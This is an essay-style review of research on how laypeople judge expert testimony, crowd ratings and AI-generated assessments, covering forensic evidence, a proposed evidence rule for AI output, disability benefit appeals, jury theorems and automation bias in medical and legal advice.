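Forensic evidence is also difficult to check because jurors often trust it before they hear it. In a 2013 study, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell asked people to judge a suspect's guilt from a fingerprint examiner's testimony. People responded in much the same way whether the examiner simply declared a match or claimed near certainty. They gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that he could have made a mistake, whether he said so to his own side's lawyer or under cross-examination. Careful wording alone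 may therefore do little to protect a defendant if jurors already take "match" to mean "certain". Plainly admitting possible error works better, though it can also make jurors discount a correct identification.

*In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) cites the Innocence Project's finding that misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions in the United States that DNA evidence later exposed. Because the figure covers only wrongful convictions, it isn't the error rate of forensic evidence in general. Courts have also continued to admit bite-mark comparisons since 2016, when a presidential advisory council concluded that the technique was far from scientifically valid.

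Martire uses the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which an unemployed hairdresser gives expert evidence about cars, to explore what persuades non-experts. A prosecutor tests her by asking about the ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a particular engine. She replies that it is a trick question, because Chevrolet didn't make that engine in 1955, and gives the timing for the 1964 model. The court accepts her as an expert. Most viewers are convinced too, although few could check her answer. She then explains her reasoning about two tyre marks, and the prosecution's own expert agrees with her. Viewers can follow this explanation, but they would probably find a confident fake with a good script just as convincing. Martire says non-experts need more help with the basis for an opinion, its certainty and the limits of the witness's field.

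### Asking what the experts believe

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2022 that courts were asking non-experts the wrong question. Under his "consensus rule", judges and jurors would ask what the relevant expert community believes instead of trying to work out whether the science is right. In the Bendectin case, the jury would decide whether scientists who study the causes of birth defects thought the drug caused them. If they did, the jury would have to accept it, and if they didn't, eight dissenting witnesses wouldn't be enough to prove it.

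The proposal resembles *Frye* but goes further. Under *Frye*, a judge considers whether scientists accept a method when deciding whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury can then reach its own view of the science. Cheng wants the jury to defer to the scientific consensus as well. He accepts that a consensus can be wrong, but argues that jurors who overrule it will be wrong more often, and that they are better able to learn what scientists think than to evaluate the studies themselves.

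Critics can reply that someone has to choose the community. Dentists who compare bite marks may agree that the method works, while statisticians and research scientists don't. A court that asked only the dentists would admit the evidence, and deciding whom else to ask takes some understanding of what the method is supposed to do. Agreement is also weak evidence when members of a field have copied their opinions from one another, as with Goldman's guru and his followers.

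Many disputes also concern questions on which no expert community has a view. Scientists may agree about whether a drug can cause an injury without having considered whether it injured a particular claimant, whose dose and medical history they have never seen. An expert would still have to apply the general finding to the case, and might do it badly. Even where a consensus exists, each side could hire a witness to describe it differently. Surveys and statements by scientific academies would help, but they take time and money.

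Cheng's rule therefore seems most useful for questions like the one about Bendectin, which have a large literature and an identifiable group of researchers. Judges already lean this way. Gatowski and her colleagues found that judges gave general acceptance more weight than the other *Daubert* criteria, perhaps because it was one they understood.

### When a machine gives the opinion

Rule 702 applies to an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party presents the AI's output without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. No rule of evidence directly prevents this. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a less extreme case,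 in which a witness presents a facial recognition result but only pressed the button and doesn't know how the system works. The opposing lawyer could not learn anything about the reliability of the match by cross-examining this witness.

The federal committee on evidence rules, which Judge Furman chairs, proposed a new Rule 707 to extend Rule 702's four requirements to machine conclusions offered without an expert. The rule would apply when the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

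National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that trial lawyers worried the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts have long admitted. Others warned that poorer litigants couldn't afford experts to analyse complex AI systems. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports the opposite concern from some lawyers, who said judges were already taking AI evidence at face value.

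The committee revised the proposal in May 2026. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. This would let a system's track record replace an explanation of its reasoning, which nobody may be able to give. But a good record on one population may not carry over to another, so under the draft note, judges would ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand. A judge without training in statistics might find that hard to answer.

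The committee didn't recommend adopting the new draft and decided to consult technical experts first. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026, and panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were slowly moving towards shelving the project. The rule would not have helped soon anyway, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

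### Disability benefits and appeals

British disability benefits have more stages of review than a trial. A claimant who disagrees with a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decision must normally ask another case manager for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to the tribunal. The tribunal panel normally consists of a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability.

DWP's quality auditors read an assessor's report to check whether the evidence in it justifies its conclusions. If the assessor misheard the claimant or didn't ask about bad days, the report could still be coherent and pass. A tribunal decides the case afresh and can ask the claimant what happens on a bad day. It can lower an award as well as raise it. DWP's reports can therefore score well with auditors even if its decisions are often overturned at tribunal, and neither the audit scores nor the tribunal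 results alone give the error rate of the original reports.

At reconsideration, a second non-expert reviews the decision. This official may have new evidence but has no more medical training than the first. Most reconsiderations leave the award unchanged, which could mean most decisions were right or that the second official defers to the first. In 2017, DWP disclosed a performance measure under which staff were to uphold 80% of original decisions at this stage, which it later dropped. Such a target is a poor way to run an audit because the right number of changes depends on how many decisions are wrong.

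Claimants do much better at tribunal. In official statistics from 2019 to 2024, they won roughly two thirds to three quarters of PIP hearings. DWP often points out that tribunals overturn only about 4 or 5% of all its initial PIP decisions. Both figures can be correct because most claimants never appeal. If 70 of 1,000 decisions reach a hearing and the tribunal changes 47 of them, it has overturned 67% of the decisions it heard and 4.7% of the total. If 5% of the other 930 decisions were also wrong, there would be another 46 or 47 errors that no tribunal saw. Some claimants with good cases give up because they are ill or find the process exhausting.

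Many appeals succeed because the claimant explains something at the hearing that wasn't in the file, so an overturned decision doesn't always mean that the case manager missed an error. The tribunal must decide whether the claimant qualified at the time of the original decision, but it can use evidence that arrived later. A case manager who read the earlier file correctly might still have refused the claim. The fault may then lie with whoever failed to collect the evidence.

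Honest disagreement can also produce a high overturn rate. Suppose 100 claimants have such borderline conditions that any competent decision-maker has a 50% chance of awarding each of them PIP. The first decision-maker refuses 50. If all 50 appeal, an equally competent tribunal will allow about 25 of the appeals, overturning half the decisions it hears. It would also have refused about 25 of the claimants who were initially awarded the benefit, but they had no reason to appeal. Looking only at appeals makes the first decision-maker seem harsh and mistaken, even though both bodies have the same standards.

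A medical member can catch errors that a case manager couldn't, such as a report that misjudges a drug's effects. But a panel may also overturn a decision because it has new evidence, can question the claimant or simply disagrees, so the overturn rate doesn't measure how much the medical member helps. Measuring that would require giving the same files and evidence to panels with and without a doctor.

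### Document review in lawsuits

Lawyers in large American cases often have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for the ones the other side is entitled to see. Junior lawyers or contractors usually make the first pass, coding each document as relevant or not. The Legal Track of TREC, a series of search-technology tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how well this works. For each topic, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority defined what counted as relevant. First-pass reviewers, including law students and staff of document-review companies, then coded a sample of documents using that definition. The teams testing search systems could dispute any coding, and the Topic Authority settled the disputes.

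The Topic Authorities reversed most of the codings that the teams disputed. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used the final codings from five topics in 2009 to estimate how the first-pass reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They reported in 2011 that the reviewers had on average found 59% of the relevant documents, and that only 32% of the documents they marked as relevant were relevant by the senior lawyer's standard.

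These averages are less bad than they sound because relevant documents were rare. Suppose a collection of 500,000 documents contains 1,000 relevant ones. Reviewers with these average scores would find 593 of them and wrongly mark about 1,280 others as relevant. That is only 0.3% of the irrelevant documents, but about twice the number of correct finds. A senior lawyer could remove these errors by reading the roughly 1,870 marked documents instead of all 500,000. The 407 relevant documents the reviewers missed would be much harder to find.

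Grossman and Cormack also found that computer-assisted review did better, with 77% of relevant documents found and 85% of its selections correct. However, Cormack had led one of the two teams whose results they used, and the teams had chosen which codings to dispute. William Webber reanalysed the data and found that individual reviewers varied widely, and that the best did about as well as the computer-assisted teams. In a later paper, Grossman and Cormack concluded that most of the disagreements they examined came from carelessness or a failure to follow the definition, and that few of the documents were borderline. Training and spot checks could prevent many such errors.

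Webber and colleagues also studied the appeals in 2010 and found that they exposed many of the reviewers' errors. Disputing every doubtful coding was expensive, but disputing only some of them biased the results, because a team has little reason to challenge a mistake in its favour. PIP appeals have the same weakness, because a claimant who receives too high an award doesn't complain. The researchers proposed that the Topic Authority also recheck a random sample of the first-pass codings, disputed or not.

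## Do groups of non-experts do better than one?

One argument for using a jury instead of a single juror is that several people are less likely to be wrong than one. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that this is true of a majority vote if there are two possible answers, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right one, and errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

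Suppose five reviewers independently judge whether a report is sound, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three of them are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 68% (34.6% for exactly three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to about 32%, which is worse than a single reviewer's.

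| Accuracy of each reviewer | One reviewer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, independent errors | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40%, independent errors | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% on average, shared misconception | 60% | 59% | 49% | 41% |

In the last row, 40% of the cases are easy, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of getting them right. In the other 60%, a misconception that all the reviewers share lowers that chance to 40%. The majority vote of a large group is right on nearly all the easy cases and wrong on nearly all the others, so adding reviewers makes the result worse even though each reviewer is right more often than not overall. A hundred laypeople who read about the 72-year-old woman with a headache and an aching jaw would probably do no better than one, because hardly any of them would know what the two symptoms can mean together.

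Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that reviewers' accuracy and independence are in fundamental tension. For example, if an institution trains all its reviewers with the same tutorial, each of them will probably make fewer mistakes, but they will all miss anything the tutorial leaves out.

### One flag or a majority

A group that audits assessments must also decide how many members have to object before it acts. The next table shows how five reviewers like the one in the first section would handle the same 1,000 assessments if their errors were independent.

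| Rule | Faulty assessments flagged (of 100) | Sound assessments flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 45 |
| At least three of five reviewers | 50 | 1 |
| At least one of five reviewers | 97 | 204 |

A group that decides by majority vote finds no more faults than one reviewer, but voting removes nearly all the false alarms. Majority voting therefore suits reviewers who override assessments. If every correction is right, accuracy rises to 94.9%, compared with 90.5% for a single reviewer and 90% without review. Acting on a flag from any one reviewer in the group suits reviewers who pass doubtful cases to an expert. The expert would read about 300 files and see 97 of the 100 faults. An institution can also give some reviewers' votes more weight, as researchers have done with people who judge debates between AI systems.

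These gains depend on the reviewers missing different faults. Suppose instead that all five recognise the same 50 faults and miss the other 50. Each still has a sensitivity of 50%, but under either rule the group finds the same 50 faults as one reviewer would, with five times the work.

### Crowds that rate surgeons

The company C-SATS has large numbers of people who aren't surgeons rate surgical videos on general qualities such as efficiency and how well the surgeon uses both hands. Many early studies used simple exercises. For example, in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (2015), Deal, Lendvay and colleagues had 203 online workers and six experts rate clips of surgical interns moving pegs, cutting patterns and tying knots. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review of 32 studies, concluded that crowds can give accurate, fast and cheap feedback,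 including on live operations, although the correlation between crowd and expert ratings was questionable or not significant in six of the studies.

A second team led by Deal tested whether a crowd could judge safety in addition to skill. When surgeons remove a gallbladder through small incisions, they are supposed to clear away enough tissue to identify the structures they are about to cut. This step, called the critical view of safety, helps them avoid cutting the bile duct by mistake. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) showed laypeople a tutorial and asked them to score short videos against written criteria. Five expert surgeons scored 40 of the videos. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean they ranked the videos in the same order.

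The crowd was also faster than the experts, who took more than five days to produce 200 ratings, while 617 crowd workers produced 8,462 in 24 hours, according to the team's conference abstract, *Concordance between crowd workers and faculty experts*. But the experts rated five of the 40 videos (12.5%) satisfactory, and the crowd rated none satisfactory. If a hospital had sent experts every video that the crowd failed, it would have sent all 40. The crowd ranked the videos much as the experts did, so a lower pass mark for the crowd's scores would probably have worked better, but experts would have had to score some of the videos to set it.

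A high correlation can also hide an error on the most important case. If an expert ranks 100 operations from safest to most dangerous, and a crowd puts 99 of them in the same order but places the most dangerous one 50th, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.98. The crowd's ranking would be good enough to tell surgeons roughly how they compare with their colleagues, but a hospital using it to find dangerous operations would miss the worst one.

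*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in a much harder operation, the removal of part of the gullet. Two specialists and more than 30 crowd workers scored 64 clips from videos of eight operations on a scale from 4 to 20. Both groups gave the same average score, 14.34, but the experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6. An average of 30 scores varies less than an average of two, but the groups also disagreed about which clips were better. Their agreement on individual clips was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd must have given at least 12.8 to the clip that the experts scored at 7.5, which made it look nearly average.

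Laypeople also struggled to tell experienced surgeons from novices in a study that shares three authors with the review. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) had 149 Danish volunteers watch surgeons remove a prostate on a simulator. The volunteers said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them in 52% of their ratings of experienced surgeons and 49% of their ratings of novices, who had never performed robotic surgery. The 25 volunteers with some healthcare education did no better than the rest. Two expert surgeons could tell the novices from the experienced surgeons, though they agreed with each other only moderately, like the physicians who reviewed hospital records.

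Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier crowds had an easier job because the surgeons they compared differed much more in skill and did simpler tasks. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) tested C-SATS on 70 videos of routine robotic operations by 48 surgeons. For gallbladder removals, trainees scored an average of 20.21 and practising surgeons 20.25. The raters may have missed a real difference, or some trainees may have been as good as the practising surgeons, since the trainees were fairly senior and took about as long to operate. No experts scored the same videos, so the study can't show which explanation is right. C-SATS gives its raters some training, and Laverty and colleagues describe them as medical personnel, so they knew more than an ordinary crowd.

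### Crowds that check the news

Fact-checkers can research only a small share of the articles posted online. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether laypeople could do some of the work. Facebook supplied 207 articles that its software had selected, for example because they were widely shared or likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. The researchers combined equal numbers of ratings from the political left and right so that partisan errors would partly cancel out.

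The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) in 49.3% of cases, and each chose a different one in 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62. Some of this disagreement may reflect different ideas of what counts as misleading. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and the website PolitiFact rated statements by Donald Trump. The two almost always agreed about whether a statement was true but only moderately about how deceptive it was.

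When the laypeople knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62. But the average of three fact-checkers is more stable than any one fact-checker's rating and therefore easier to match, so this doesn't mean that 22 laypeople are better than one fact-checker. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the other three as well as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average.

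Allen and colleagues also used the crowd's ratings to sort the articles into true and not true. A group of 26 laypeople was right about 83% of the time on articles that all the fact-checkers had put in the same category, and 74% of the time on the rest, where some of the errors may be the fact-checkers' own. Being wrong on about one article in six, even when the fact-checkers agreed, may be acceptable for deciding which articles to show to fewer people or send to a fact-checker first, but the crowd's ratings would be a poor basis for publicly labelling an article false.

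The result might not hold on a website where anyone can report an article. Allen and colleagues chose who rated each article, whereas an organised group could flood an open reporting system with complaints about true stories it dislikes. The errors in those complaints would be far from independent, even if many people sent them.

### Guessing which findings will hold up

Psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the original result. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict which of 27 findings had been replicated. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

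If the participants had been 59% accurate on every finding and their errors had been independent, a majority of five would also have been right about 67% of the time. A summary of the evidence by someone who understood the statistics therefore helped one layperson about as much as four independent colleagues would have. But it isn't clear how much the laypeople contributed to the 67%. A computer program that predicted success whenever the evidence was strong might have done as well without any information about what the experiments tested.

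### What an ordinary observer can see

In all these tasks, laypeople could see some of what they had to judge. They can tell smooth movements from clumsy ones and notice when a headline is far-fetched or a psychological finding doesn't fit anyone they know. They do worse when they can't see the fault, as when a surgeon moves confidently but cuts in the wrong place. Both the crowd and the experts gave sixteen of the gallbladder videos top marks for technique, but both groups' average safety scores for those videos were too low to pass.

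The raters also worked separately, so some of their errors could cancel out. People who knew the field had usually made the task easier first by writing criteria for a safe operation or summarising the strength of the evidence. An institution that wanted a crowd to review disability reports would need similar help from physiotherapists and doctors. Otherwise, five case managers who read the same fluent but mistaken account of a claimant's knees are likely to accept it for the same reasons.

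### Users who look for faults in AI systems

People who use an AI system may notice faults that its developers don't. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where users could search for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In a three-week trial, 45 university students submitted 164 reports. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Three quarters of the reports involved comparisons of this kind, which a reviewer can make without knowing how an image generator works.

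Deng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which disabled people reviewed AI-generated images and noticed that these mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, often looking sad and lonely. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai‘i, cites research in which community members found culturally specific harms that standard evaluations had missed. These are believable examples of users seeing what specialists had overlooked, but they don't show how often it happens. A better test would be to give users and specialists the same system and the same amount of time, then count the faults that only one group found.

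The students' searches also overlapped considerably. More than two thirds of the labels they used for affected groups were about race or gender, and no student labelled a report with both education and disability. Students who looked at more of the experts' worked examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but many of their reports were variations on those examples. This is the tension between productivity and independence that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe. Showing the students which topics others had neglected may have helped a little, since 12 of the 45 said it encouraged them to explore those topics. Even a wide search by a group may miss some faults. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that depend on how one person interacts with a personalised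 system.

In a larger audit, the crowd shared the misconceptions it was supposed to detect. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play characters of different races, genders and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations. The choices differed between groups in 506 situations. The study then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which one in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement would be about this high if each person had a 62% chance of picking the more popular case. Over 8,010 choices, this weak preference was still enough to produce a ranking, with 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 if people had chosen at random.

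Participants noticed some things that the size of a difference doesn't show. One pointed out that the model had made Native American visitors to a fishing tournament seem less sociable than Hispanic ones. But the case that more participants choose isn't necessarily the more harmful one, and participants sometimes passed over stereotypes they believed. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was realistic. Others complained when the model contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, a participant said the numbers seemed wrong because women are more attentive to children. Adding more people who hold these stereotypes would only make a wrong ranking look more certain,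 so Alexander and colleagues recommend recording dissenting views and recruiting people from the groups the model portrays.

Auditors can also pick up the same errors from a shared tool. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from other AI programs. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted, with little change, the programs' judgements about what counted as a failure. If many auditors do this with the same program, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the program's judgement.

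## What happens when non-experts check AI-generated assessments?

The auditors who accepted another program's judgements about shopping assistants showed automation bias, or too much trust in a machine. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and sometimes followed its instructions even though reliable instruments showed they were wrong.

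*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. A reviewer makes an omission error by never asking about a missing test because the AI's report didn't mention it, and a commission error by accepting a wrong diagnosis.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*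 adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, which is a problem for non-experts because they find most specialist output hard to check.

### Writing that never hesitates

People who write about a subject they don't understand often hesitate, misuse terms, or write clumsy sentences where their knowledge runs out. Readers who can't judge the content can still notice these signs and become more careful. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so these readers get no such warning. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* points out that people who know a topic well can easily spot nonsense in a model's answer, while people who don't are more likely to miss it.

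Readers can't reliably tell when text is AI-generated. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly better than chance. In one of these, people who had been told that their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the warning. Readers who correctly identify AI-generated text still have to check whether it is right.

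How much of automation bias comes from fluency itself is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency contributes but found no study that had tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in good and bad prose. The best available evidence comes from comparing a written explanation with no explanation.

### Six hundred people look at moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI system's help. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two.

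Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. They would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI's answer every time, so disagreeing with it lowered their accuracy by more than seven points.

With *a* = 10/12, the override inequality from the first section implies that disagreeing with the AI improves accuracy only if *f*, the share of right answers that people spoil, is less than a fifth of *s*, the share of wrong ones that they correct. Final accuracy was 75.8%, so *f* was about nine percentage points above that limit, whatever *s* was. For example, if participants corrected 40% of the AI's errors, the limit was 8% of its right answers, but they must have spoiled about 17%.

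The gain also came mostly from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer, an error that leads to an unnecessary trip to the doctor. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points. Half the images showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. Missing a melanoma is the more serious error because it may delay treatment until it is too late.

Participants received one of four kinds of help. Some got only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. The others also got either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanatory paragraph written by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

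| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four kinds of help, written explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with a prediction alone, an explanation added 4.8 points to the gain from a right prediction and 6.5 points to the loss from a wrong one. The extra loss was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not. Explanations helped on balance because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time.

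The explanations raised accuracy by making people disagree with the predictions less often, not by helping them tell good predictions from bad ones. If the explanations had persuaded people to accept every prediction, accuracy would have risen to 83.3%, but nobody would have been reviewing the predictions.

The way the researchers produced the explanations partly explains this. One AI model made the diagnosis, and a second, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V seldom cited features that weren't in the photograph, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson could see some in that mole.

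Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople most strongly preferred written explanations to heat maps and similar images where the dermatologists thought the explanation was poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and a newer model with different instructions might be more cautious.

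### Were the physicians better reviewers?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, which might show any of 34 skin conditions, rather than choosing between two answers. The AI was right on about four fifths of the images. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that expertise had protected them.

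This conclusion needs some care because the laypeople began at about 70% and had more accuracy to lose. Physicians who began at 11.5% could not have lost 21 points. The physicians also finished much further below the deference baseline than the laypeople did. They would have been right about 80% of the time if they had put the AI's diagnosis first on every image. With the AI's help, at least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they probably often listed its answer below one of their own. A physician with a real patient would ask questions and examine the skin, so these results don't show how physicians would do in a clinic.

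The comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were correct only on images that the AI got right. After adjusting for other differences, they found a deferential share about seven percentage points higher among students. Some of these participants may have been weak at diagnosis rather than deferential. A participant who doesn't know the answer will fail on the images that the AI gets wrong, even without following it, and each participant saw only two or three such images.

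In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu offers a plausible account of the difference. He says experts evaluate an explanation against what they already know, but for a less experienced person, the explanation can become part of the evidence.

Some participants judged each image before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction from the start. Seeing it first raised the share of deferential laypeople by about eight percentage points on average, although this could have been chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but this offers limited reassurance, because when an AI is usually right, people can stop noticing its errors without much effect on average accuracy.

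### Medical answers that sound right

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different group of about 100 laypeople.

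In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were just as confident when they were wrong. In the second, participants judged whether each answer was valid without knowing who had written it. They accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

The laypeople's sensitivity was 13% and their false-alarm rate was 5%. If they had screened all 150 of GPT-3's answers for a doctor, they would have flagged about nine of the 66 poor answers and four of the 84 good ones. The doctor would have had little to read, but about 57 poor answers would have gone out to patients. The laypeople would also have flagged the real doctors' answers more often than the poor AI ones.

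One question shows how this could happen. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no in abrupt, slightly untidy sentences, explaining that a collapsed lung usually causes the problem and describing the drain that treats it. GPT-3 wrote one smooth sentence saying that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Participants generally found the AI's answers easier to understand, and a reader who knows nothing about lungs may well mistake a cautious tone for good judgement.

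One weakness of the reference standard is that the physicians who graded GPT-3's answers knew that an AI had written them. Six other physicians who graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the answers in the "low accuracy" group may therefore have been more accurate than their label indicated, and the laypeople's true sensitivity could have been somewhat higher than 13%.

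A conversation gives the user more chances to notice a mistake, but it can also go wrong in more ways. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, early 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache. The participants had to name the conditions that might explain the problem and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some talked to one of three language models from 2024, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

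The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people who didn't use them. The two groups were about equally accurate in deciding what to do, and most people in both chose wrongly.

Part of the problem was that users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, so users would have scored about twice as well if they had copied down every suggestion. Instead, they chose among the suggestions, and did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those in users'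 final answers.

Users had some reason to distrust the models. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told by a model to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Newer models may give more consistent advice, but Bean and colleagues doubt that better scores on medical tests will automatically help users, because the models they tested already did very well on their own.

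### Legal advice

There is less research on law, and most of it measures trust rather than whether people detect errors. In three experiments reported in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues had a total of 288 people read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of advice apart somewhat better than chance, so mistaking the model's advice for a lawyer's may not explain the preference. The researchers didn't ask participants to find mistakes, so the results don't show whether participants would have noticed wrong advice.

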